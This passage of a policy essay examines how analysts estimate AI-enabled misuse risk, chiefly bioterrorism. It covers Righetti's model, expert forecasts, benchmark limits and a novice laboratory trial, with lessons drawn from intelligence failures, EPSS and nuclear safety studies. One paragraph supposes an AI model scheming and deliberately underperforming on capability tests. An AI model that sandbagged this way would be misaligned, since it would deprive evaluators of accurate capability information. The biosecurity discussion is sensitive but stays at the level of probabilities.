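This discrepancy hardly affects the estimate of today's risk but greatly affects the estimate of what AI adds. If the attempt rates of both groups without doctorates were 30 times lower, AI would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.12% to 0.28%, slightly more than doubling it, compared with an eightfold rise under the original rounded values. Most of the remaining increase would come from trained biologists, whose laboratory success also doubles in the scenario.

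The higher rate may still be more accurate, because public records miss many attempts. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. An undercount that large would be enough to close the gap between his two estimates, although the appendix already makes some allowance for missing cases. The rate can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so even an accurate long-run average could be wrong for a particular year.

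### Whether AI would make people more willing

Righetti doubles the attempt rates of people without a doctorate. He explains this only in a footnote, where he suggests that more people might try if they knew that AI had greatly improved their chances.

The direction is plausible. Many sources cite difficulty as a reason why terrorists have avoided infectious viruses, and lone attackers usually choose simple plots. If difficulty puts people off, an easier method should attract some of them. On the other hand, the COVID-19 pandemic showed everyone how much harm a virus can do, yet it does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of ISIS or al-Qaeda. Neither point tells an analyst whether attempts would rise by a tenth, double or increase tenfold. The choice makes a large difference to the result, as a calculation with the rounded values shows:

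| Attempt rates of people without a doctorate in laboratory biology | Annual probability of an epidemic with AI | Increase from 0.17% |
|---|---|---|
| Do not change | 0.8% | 4.7 times |
| Double, as Righetti assumes | 1.4% | 7.9 times |
| Rise as much as their laboratory success | 6.4% | 37 times |

Unlike the analyst in the earlier extortion example, Righetti did not raise his estimate of intent by as much as his estimate of capability. But capability is still his only reason for changing the intent estimate, and he has no data on how strongly capability affects intent.

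Estimates of laboratory success also partly reflect willingness, because people who keep trying are more likely to succeed. Righetti estimates that the number of people still trying falls by about half each time the duration doubles, based on evidence ranging from bomb plots to gym memberships. Of those who put in a month, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In the survey he used, 63% of the expected successes among graduates came from people who would work for at least a year. AI could therefore raise the success rate without making anyone more willing to start, by helping people succeed before they would have given up.

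### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of Righetti's report and gave their own estimates for each parameter. Their median estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic was 0.1% before the AI scenario and 0.6% with it. The experts alone expected a smaller change, from 0.2% to 0.6%, and thought the number of able people would rise from 75,000 to 350,000 rather than to 981,000.

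Three of the eleven reviewers declined to raise the attempt rate in the AI scenario or questioned doing so, and one called it "too speculative". Another thought attempts would increase in every group. The reviewers also disagreed about the biologists, who account for most of today's risk in the model. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, for example because they tend to be better off, while two argued that they are more likely to.

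The reviewers' estimates for today's risk were close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read his reasoning first, and he acknowledges that giving them more information risked anchoring them. Their ranges are more informative. The typical 90% range covered about a factor of 10 for the number of people involved, 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths. Evidently, knowing more about one factor did not make the reviewers confident in the total.

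### Forecasts that depend on a benchmark result

A larger survey, which Righetti helped to write, avoided this anchoring problem because its participants had not seen his estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Laboratory accidents counted as well as attacks. Participants then gave the probability again under 13 hypothetical scenarios for what AI could do.

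In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It rose to only 1.25% on the assumption that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza.

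These two answers are strange together because making a virus is much closer to an attack than scoring well on written questions. If half of all non-experts could make one, the risk should be at least as high as it is when a model gets a good score. The experts may have given the test score too much weight. They may also have reasoned that a model this good at virology would help trained attackers too. The two medians are close enough that the difference could be noise.

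Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts were right, estimates of the real risk should then have risen to about 1.5%, unless new safeguards had offset the increase. The institute later surveyed a different group of 77 experts and superforecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The second group may have known about safeguards, or may not have known about o3's result. A benchmark may also seem more alarming when people imagine a model passing it than after one has passed.

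The first survey also covered defenders, whom the cyber models leave out. Experts estimated the risk if AI companies prevented users from getting around their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. For the scenario in which half of non-experts could make influenza, these measures lowered the median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. If these forecasts are right, the same AI capability could quadruple the risk or leave it near its old level, depending on whether the measures are in place.

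### How well the biology tests measure capability

So far, capability has been the factor that analysts supposedly know best. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that determining whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound theory of how the harm would occur and a robust testing method. Existing tests are less robust than their precise scores suggest.

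In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' tests. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. AI models were already close to the maximum score on most of the public benchmarks. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they consider a high score ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of the real work.

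The quality of most other tests could not be judged because companies published so little about them. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. That score would be impossible if the maximum was 100%, but Anthropic had not published the maximum. Four of the eight companies had released no information about biological evaluations.

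Sceptics also object that written tests cannot measure manual skill or access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg agree that the tests largely miss both, but they doubt that manual skill matters as much as some sceptics think. They conclude that the tests are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody can rule out this possibility. They therefore support Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

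### The trial with novices

Ho and Berg thought that answering the sceptics would probably require trials in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, with Righetti as a senior author, reported such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). This is the 153-participant study that CSIS contrasted with a more alarming written one. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. About half had only the internet. The others also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. They also got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end.

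Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

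The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. A 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. That excludes the 10-point improvement in Righetti's scenario, at least for these models and tasks. However, his hypothetical trial would last three months and require participants to complete the whole process, not separate steps.

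Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

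Hong and colleagues left out some of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They also paid their participants, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti estimates that about half of the attackers who put in one month would give up before the end of a second. The trial therefore measured what novices can do if they persist, which is a reasonable way to test capability but would overstate the success of people who lose interest. On the other hand, an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI and a much better model than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

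### How the trial changed forecasts of risk

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 participants to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the real figure. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%. So experts underestimated how well AI would do on the written virology test, then overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

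After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants also agreed more than before, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so this agreement does not necessarily indicate accuracy.

Parry and colleagues also asked participants to forecast the risk if a future trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of people without it. The median forecast was 0.7%, a little more than double the original 0.3%, so participants did not assume that risk rises in proportion to novices' skill. Righetti's model produces a similar increase. If laboratory success becomes five times as high for everyone without a doctorate in laboratory biology, and attempt rates do not change, the risk rises by a factor of 2.2, because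 trained biologists make most of the attempts that could succeed today.

Newer written tests again give more alarming results than laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month as the trial, covers biology problems that people solve on a computer. It reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and that novices using AI often performed nearly as well as human experts or better. They did no better with AI on one benchmark, which required long answers about virology.

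The choice between these two measurements affects the risk estimate in Righetti's model, but less than the attempt rate does. If AI multiplied the laboratory success of everyone without a doctorate by 1.4, as in the typical laboratory task, today's risk would rise by about 12%. If it multiplied their success by 3.4, as on the computer problems, the risk would rise by about 73%. Varying only the biologists' attempt rate across Righetti's 90% range would put today's risk anywhere from about 0.07% to 1.3% a year. Those rates correspond to one epidemic roughly every 1,500 years and one every 80 years, both too rare for anyone to learn which is right by waiting.

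## The same problem in military intelligence, software security and nuclear safety

Epidemics caused by terrorists are too rare to show whether analysts give capability too much weight, but other fields have a longer record. Intelligence agencies can count an adversary's weapons but have to infer what its leaders want. Security teams can rate the damage a software flaw would allow before they know whether anyone will exploit it. Nuclear engineers know how often a pump fails but not how often someone will try to sabotage a power station.

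### Inferring intentions from weapons

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) compares how political leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term intentions. It covers British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials.

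In all three cases, the agencies inferred intentions largely from weapons. Under Carter, the American agencies disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, but all treated its military strength as the main evidence. Those that thought it was stronger also expected it to be more aggressive. In the 1980s, the agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces, and Yarhi-Milo considers this an important reason why they overstated Soviet hostility, which they couldn't measure as they could weapons. The agencies did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had.

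The leaders instead looked at what the adversary did and relied heavily on their impressions of the people they met. In 1978, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention the Soviet military build-up, although including it would have strengthened Brzezinski's hawkish case. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over four summits. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and concluded that Hitler would keep his word.

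Yarhi-Milo explains the agencies' behaviour with what she calls the organizational expertise hypothesis. Weapons are hard to hide and easy to count, so agencies spend most of their resources on tracking them and become very good at it. When asked what the adversary intends, they have no straightforward way to find out and a strong incentive to apply the expertise they already have, which produces a streetlight effect across the whole organisation.

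The rival explanation is that weapons are good evidence of intentions, because a state that pays for a large army may well plan to use it. Yarhi-Milo's main argument against this is that leaders rarely used the same evidence to judge intentions. That supports her view that the agencies' expertise determined which evidence they chose, but the leaders may have been neglecting useful evidence. The British case is also less clear than the American ones, because the Foreign Office handled political intelligence and the military chiefs therefore had a good reason to concentrate on weapons.

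She did not test whether the agencies or the leaders were right, which would have required establishing what the German and Soviet leaders intended at the time. Later events do not clearly favour either method. Reagan's impression of Gorbachev seems to have served him well, while Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was disastrous. The British military chiefs estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. An analyst who stopped counting weapons and relied on her impressions of people instead could easily do worse.

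The American estimates were also partly circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions, sometimes without noticing. An AI risk model could have the same flaw. An expert might rate a tool as dangerous because she expects criminals to adopt it, then expect criminals to adopt it because she rated it as dangerous.

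The agencies had one better excuse than AI risk analysts do for inferring intentions from capabilities: a state chooses its own arsenal, so a build-up is some evidence of what it plans. How well a commercial AI model performs on a hacking test depends on the choices of its developer, usually made for reasons unrelated to crime. A high score may give criminals a reason to try something new, but it is weaker evidence of their intentions than German rearmament was of Hitler's.

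### The will to fight in Afghanistan and Ukraine

US intelligence agencies made two forecasting errors within a year. According to the South China Morning Post, they predicted that the Afghan army would hold out against the Taliban for up to a year, and that Russia's war in Ukraine would be over in 14 days. Kabul fell within days in August 2021. Ukraine was still fighting when a Senate committee questioned the agencies' leaders in May 2022, nearly 12 weeks after the invasion.

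The agencies overrated the Afghans' resolve and underrated the Ukrainians', so raising or lowering all their estimates of will would not have fixed both forecasts. But in each case they overrated the side that looked stronger on paper. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said after Kabul fell that the Afghan army had the training, size and capability to defend the country. Russia had far more troops and equipment than Ukraine. Giving too much weight to what they could count would explain both errors, though two well-known failures are not enough to show that this was the cause.

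It is also unclear how much of the error about Ukraine was about its will to fight. In March 2022, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this a bad assessment on his part (Associated Press, *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit*, 2022). Two months later, he told senators that analysts had judged the two sides' capacity to fight, and that no intelligence assessment had ever said Ukraine lacked the will (Washington Examiner, *US officials concede errors on 'will to fight' in Afghanistan and Ukraine*).

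The agencies' measurements were still inadequate under the second account. In U.S. *Senate Hearing 117-960*, Berrier accepts that the agencies overestimated Russia's military. They had watched two decades of reforms and campaigns in Chechnya, Georgia and Syria from outside, but had not seen what he called a "hollow force", short of sergeants, leadership training and effective doctrine. Their figures for troops and equipment covered only part of Russia's capability, much as a benchmark covers only part of what an attacker needs.

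Better methods were already available. After Iraqi forces gave way to Islamic State in 2014, the US Army paid the research organisation RAND to develop ways of assessing the will to fight. *Blind Spots* (White, 2024) cites RAND's Ben Connable, the leading American researcher on the subject, who says that the military resisted a focused study of Afghanistan. White blames a system in which policymakers and commanders set intelligence agencies' questions and mostly ask about weapons and foreign leaders. Analysts therefore have little reason to study a population's resolve until it matters, when it is too late to start.

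White traces such failures back to Vietnam, but he does not count the times the agencies judged a population's resolve correctly, so his list cannot show how often a focus on weapons misleads them. He does credit them with anticipating Vladimir Putin's aggressive intentions before the invasion, so they can sometimes judge intent. A leader's plan may be evident from orders and troop movements, but many Ukrainians may not have known how they would respond until the invasion began.

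White wants agencies to begin long-term research on populations without waiting for a request. The response so far is more modest. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, convened a working group on the problem, according to the Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight*. KTVZ reported that a review was using the two countries as case studies to find better indicators.

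In the risk formula, the Afghan army and the Ukrainians were both defenders, so these failures are more relevant to defender response than to attackers' intent. They show the danger of holding defence constant because it is hard to predict. But an army's collapse can spread within days as each unit sees the others give up. Thousands of firms that decide separately when to patch their software are less likely to all fail together, and their average behaviour should be easier to forecast.

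### Iraq before 2003

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a threat they can't observe. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had little direct evidence, because UN inspectors had left the country in 1998. But Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, so the analysts assumed that he still wanted such weapons and was hiding them.

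After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its capability in 1991. The presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that analysts had been too attached to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions.

These assumptions influenced how the analysts read ambiguous evidence. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, the CIA thought they were for enriching uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they probably weren't. The tubes turned out to be for conventional rockets. Some analysts also took a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. An empty warehouse should have lowered their estimate at least a little, unless they thought inspectors were just as likely to find it empty if Iraq had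 the weapons.

The assumption about intent was partly right, since the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his capability once sanctions ended. But the analysts mistakenly treated that intent as evidence of existing capability. Since 2007, US intelligence standards have required analysts to distinguish evidence from assumptions and to explain how uncertain they are.

Someone estimating the risk of AI misuse is less likely to make this mistake, because she can test a commercial model instead of guessing its abilities from its users' motives. She is more likely to make it when she suspects that the model is hiding something. If she assumes that it is scheming, she may treat a high score as evidence of a dangerous capability and a low score as evidence that it failed on purpose. Either score would then confirm her suspicion, and she could no longer learn from the test what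 the model can do.

### How many severe software flaws attackers use

Software security has much better data on what attackers do. For years, many companies used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, to decide which flaws to repair first. The score depends on how hard a flaw is to exploit, for example whether the attacker needs a password, and on how much harm an attack could do to the system. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores of 9.0 or more as Critical.

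A severity score does not predict whether anyone will exploit a flaw. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, quotes a warning from FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, that nobody should use the score alone to assess risk. But companies need some way to set priorities, because they can't fix every flaw. In one study of several hundred companies, the typical company repaired only about 15% of its open flaws in a month.

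Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, show how much effort this wastes. They collected records of attempted attacks from July 2016 to December 2022 and found attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. That share is not comparable with the 1.4% reported for 2026, because it includes any recorded attempt over six and a half years. They then checked which of the flaws published by 1 December 2022 attackers tried to use in the next 30 days.

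About 110,000 flaws, more than half of the total, had a High or Critical score. Attackers tried to use roughly 6% of these. Among flaws that scored at least 9.1, the figure was 6.1%. (The paper's other numbers imply about 9% for this group, but either way attackers ignored at least nine in ten of them.)

Severity still helped predict which flaws would be targeted. Fewer than 2% of flaws scoring below 7 attracted exploitation attempts, so High or Critical flaws were about three times as likely to attract them. Companies that started with the severe flaws did better than chance, but they were wrong to treat severity as a measure of the whole risk.

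### Predicting attacks from earlier attacks

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, introduced a score for the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw. The first version needed 16 facts about a flaw and worked in a spreadsheet. The third version, described in a 2023 paper, uses 1,477, including the software's maker, the flaw's age, whether anyone has published code to exploit it, and how often people have mentioned it on Twitter.

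The system learns from attempted attacks recorded by security organisations' sensors, some of which protect real companies while others are decoys to attract attackers. From this data, a model learns which kinds of flaw attackers went on to use. Each day it updates its estimate of the probability that attackers will try to use each published flaw in the next 30 days. The model takes severity ratings as an input and learns from the attack data how much weight to give them, so the designers did not have to decide this themselves.

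This table compares some ways of choosing which flaws to repair, using the attempts recorded in December 2022:

| Flaws to repair | Share of all published flaws | Share of attacked flaws included | Share of chosen flaws attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | about 6% |
| EPSS probability of 8.8% or more | 7.3% | 82% | about 45% |
| EPSS probability of 36% or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
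| US government list of known exploited flaws | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

With EPSS, a company could cover the same share of attacked flaws as with severity scores while repairing one eighth as many. The government list, which the cybersecurity agency CISA maintains, names flaws that attackers have definitely used and that federal agencies must repair. Attackers tried to exploit more than half of its 866 entries that month, but about 94% of the flaws they tried to exploit were not on the list. A flaw's absence from the list is therefore very little reassurance that attackers are not targeting it.

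The probabilities were also accurate. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 would be perfect. Someone who gave every flaw the average chance of about 4% would have scored about 0.038.

EPSS also has a streetlight problem. Most of the sensors detect only attacks that someone has already described. They usually monitor equipment connected to the public internet, so they are less likely to detect attacks on medical devices or industrial machinery. They record an attempt even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. They also can't distinguish criminals' attempts from researchers', though Jacobs and colleagues doubt that researchers account for much of the activity.

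*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS also leaves out the damage an attack would do and the protections a particular company has. A company that replaced severity with EPSS would therefore still be relying on a partial measure. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), defenders often combine severity and EPSS. Some use a system called SSVC, in which they decide what to do based on whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the computer is and how much the organisation depends on it.

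EPSS predicts attempts from earlier attempts, without assuming anything about what attackers want. This works because there are so many attempts. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million observations, each recording that someone tried to use a particular flaw on a particular day. On average, that is more than 500 days of attacks for every flaw that attackers used. Analysts might be able to collect data on a similar scale for AI-assisted fraud, but not for bioterrorism.

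EPSS cannot score a flaw that nobody has published, and AI models are now finding such flaws quickly. Its third version was also trained on only one year of attacks at a time. If a new AI model suddenly let criminals exploit flaws that had been too difficult for them, the forecasts would be too low until the sensors had recorded enough of the new attacks.

### What the Reactor Safety Study left unquantified

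In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a nuclear power station was to have a catastrophic accident. No such accident had happened, so the Commission couldn't estimate the likelihood from past accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the Commission's staff directed a three-year, $3 million project to calculate it. They published the results in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400).

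The team began with a possible fault, such as a broken pipe, and drew an event tree that branched according to whether each safety system worked. They used fault trees to work out how likely each system was to fail, based on failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves. They then multiplied the probabilities along each branch to get the chance of the accident it represented.

The Reactor Safety Study deliberately did not calculate the risk of sabotage. It argued instead that thick walls and backup cooling would make a reactor hard to sabotage, and that the worst sabotage should do no more harm than the worst accident. This puts an upper limit on the harm from each attack but doesn't estimate how many attacks to expect. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, agreed with the decision to leave out sabotage,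 because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. Whether anyone can assign useful probabilities to terrorists' choices is still in dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the regulation of reactors, tightened its security standards without an estimate of how likely sabotage was.

Leaving sabotage out was more honest than inventing a figure, but it meant that the total covered only the accidents whose risk the team had been able to calculate. The study's executive summary compared reactor accidents with other dangers in a way that suggested the risk was acceptable, and a reader could easily have taken the total as the full risk of a nuclear power station.

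The study named human error as an important cause of accidents, but the team could not quantify people's ability to improvise once an accident had begun, as operators did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. That omission made the estimated risk too high. But Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. If that conclusion was wrong, the estimate was too low.

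The review panel could not tell which errors were larger, so it did not know whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. It was certain only that the study had understated its uncertainty. One reason was "common cause" failure, when a single event disables several safety systems. Suppose that two systems each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million times. But if an event such as a flood disables both once in every 10,000 times, they will fail together about 100 times as often as multiplying their failure rates suggests, an error that accurate data on each system would not reveal.

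In another case, the team had two estimates of how likely the emergency shutdown system was to fail, and one was a million times the other. They took the geometric mean, which differed from each estimate by a factor of 1,000. Lewis and colleagues called this "most deplorable", partly because the lower estimate was irrelevant to the question. The result looked like any other number in the calculation, although the team had almost no evidence for it.

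The team had also defended its method by comparing predicted failure rates with observed ones in 50 cases, and all the predictions were within a factor of four. But Lewis and colleagues pointed out that these cases were simple devices, such as meters and switches, for which engineers already had failure data. The comparison did not show that the method worked for a whole reactor.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study, arguing that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high. But it also found the study's error margins too narrow by a factor of 13. Although critics and defenders disagreed about the level of risk, both thought the study understated its uncertainty.

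### Three Mile Island

In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted that outside experts had not reviewed the study properly. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The Commission's investigators thought human error was almost certainly responsible for the most serious aspects of the accident, according to Time's *Human error is to blame*. They said the plant's equipment could have prevented the serious consequences if people had let it work.

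The Reactor Safety Study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission's research and rules did not adequately reflect this. Regulators had paid more attention to dramatic accidents, such as the sudden break of a very large pipe. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the accident restored the credibility of the study, which the Commission had partly rejected only weeks earlier.

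One accident cannot show that the study's probabilities were right, but it does suggest that a risk model can help people focus on the right causes even when its total shouldn't be trusted. Murray and colleagues recommend using their cyber models in much the same way. The history is also evidence against leaving a factor out because the data on it are poor. The study's estimates of human error were rough, but the regulators would have been better prepared if they had acted on them.

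After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better operator training and better-designed control rooms. It now uses calculated probabilities in much of its work, but combines them with engineers' judgement, as it explains in its description of the method.

Nuclear engineers have advantages that AI risk analysts lack. Similar pumps and valves run for decades in many reactors, so engineers can estimate their failure rates better over time, while developers often replace an AI model within months. Engineers estimating equipment failures also don't have to account for an adversary, such as a saboteur or a criminal with an AI model, who might look for the safety system most likely to fail and attack it. Sabotage is the part of nuclear risk that most resembles AI misuse, and the Reactor Safety Study gave no probability for it.

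## Whether estimates of intent can be tested

Some people would turn the Reactor Safety Study's treatment of sabotage into a general rule that analysts should estimate what attackers could do and leave out how likely they are to try. Nobody can observe a person's intent directly. People can hide it, fake it, or change it overnight after an analyst has spent months estimating it. The analyst can also defend her estimate whatever happens, by saying that the attackers are waiting if no attack comes, or that she always knew they were dangerous if one does.

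Someone estimating intent can also choose the answer that suits her. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, she could raise or lower the biologists' attempt rate by a factor of ten without contradicting any recorded event. A company that wanted to release an AI model could pick the low figure, and a campaigner against the release could pick the high one. Choosing a convenient test score is harder because an opponent can rerun the test.

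Military planners have long followed a similar rule, preparing for what an enemy can do instead of what they expect him to do. A leader can change his plans in a day, but weapons take years to build, so a country that waits for signs of hostility may have no time to arm. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, want intelligence agencies to take leaders' public statements more seriously. But they accept that favouring observable capabilities was often rational, because leaders bluff and agencies can't study everything.

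Some writers on AI policy extend the argument to AI models. They consider an AI system's intent too ambiguous to assess, and would base warnings of catastrophe on trends in benchmark scores instead. They add that if the danger turns out to be small, monitoring these trends will have cost little. That is a good argument for monitoring, but a weaker one for expensive restrictions.

In 2006, the director of the US National Counterproliferation Center gave the opposite advice. He testified that the key questions were about the intentions and capabilities of actual adversaries. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he warned that focusing on technology alone could lead people to "speculate on nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality".

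### Three meanings of "untestable"

People who call an estimate of intent untestable may mean that it fits every possible outcome, that it is too vague to score, or that only very rare events could contradict it.

An analyst who treats every outcome as support for an estimate isn't testing it. Analysts who took a lack of evidence in Iraq as a sign of concealment made this mistake with a claim about capability, that Iraq had weapons. The fault was in how they handled the evidence, and an analyst can avoid it by writing down beforehand what would change her mind.

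Judgements of intent can also turn out plainly wrong. US officials expected Russia to give Syria's government only material, financial and similar support, but in autumn 2015 Russia intervened directly in the war. Bick and Potter count this as a failure, along with the surprise annexation of Crimea in 2014. They add that the agencies foresaw Putin's later invasion of Ukraine only after obtaining specific intelligence on his plans.

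The same cases suggest that leaders find it easier to lie about their immediate plans than their long-term aims. Putin assured Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea, and days before invading Ukraine he told the German chancellor that he would pull back troops. Yet he had described his aims for Ukraine fairly consistently for years. Bick and Potter chose these examples knowing how they ended, however, and they don't count the threats that leaders never carried out.

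The claim that "terrorists are increasingly interested in AI" is too vague to score. An analyst could instead give a 20% probability that, by the end of 2027, prosecutors somewhere will charge a person with using an AI model to try to make a biological weapon. Claims about capability can be just as vague. Nobody can score the claim that a model gives novices "meaningful help" until someone specifies how much help is meaningful.

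### Why rare attacks are a problem for both sides

The objection about rare events is harder to answer. Suppose that one analyst puts the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% and another puts it at 1.0%, roughly Righetti's figures before and after his AI scenario. Every year without an epidemic slightly favours the lower figure. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one estimate divided by its probability under the other. After *n* years without an epidemic, it is:

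(0.9985 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ

This ratio reaches 10 after about 270 years. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely would then be 91% confident in the lower one. After ten years, the ratio would be only 1.09, and her confidence would have risen from 50% to 52%. An epidemic would be more informative, but would favour the higher figure by a factor of only 6.7. AI and the people who misuse it will also have changed many times within those 270 years.

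An analyst who relies on capability has to wait just as long to test her estimate. In Righetti's scenario, the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, mostly because of what AI enables people to do rather than a change in their willingness. If the analyst infers that increase from a virology benchmark, running the benchmark again can confirm the score but not the risk. Inferring the risk from the score requires an assumption about how many people will try. Leaving the attempt rate out of her report hides that assumption from readers, but her estimate still depends on it.

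The attempt rate is actually easier to test than the total risk, because people attempt attacks more often than they succeed. Righetti's rounded values before the AI scenario imply about 2.6 attempts a year, most of them by people who could not succeed:

(150,000 × 0.3 + 20 million × 0.03 + 200 million × 0.01) ÷ 1 million = 2.6

If the authorities heard of every attempt, and attempts were independent, one year without a report would favour a rate ten times lower by a likelihood ratio of about 11. If they heard of only one attempt in ten, it would take about ten years without a report to reach a ratio of 10. The main obstacle is that nobody knows what share of attempts they hear of.

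### Evidence about attempts

Common crimes provide evidence much faster. In the earlier extortion example, 1,000 criminals made either 2,000 or 6,000 attempts a year. If victims reported a quarter of these, the police would receive about 42 reports a month in the first case and 125 in the second. A few months of reports would distinguish the two cases, even if gangs tended to attack in bursts. The comparison would be misleading if firms became more willing to report attempts, so an analyst would want a second source, such as insurance claims.

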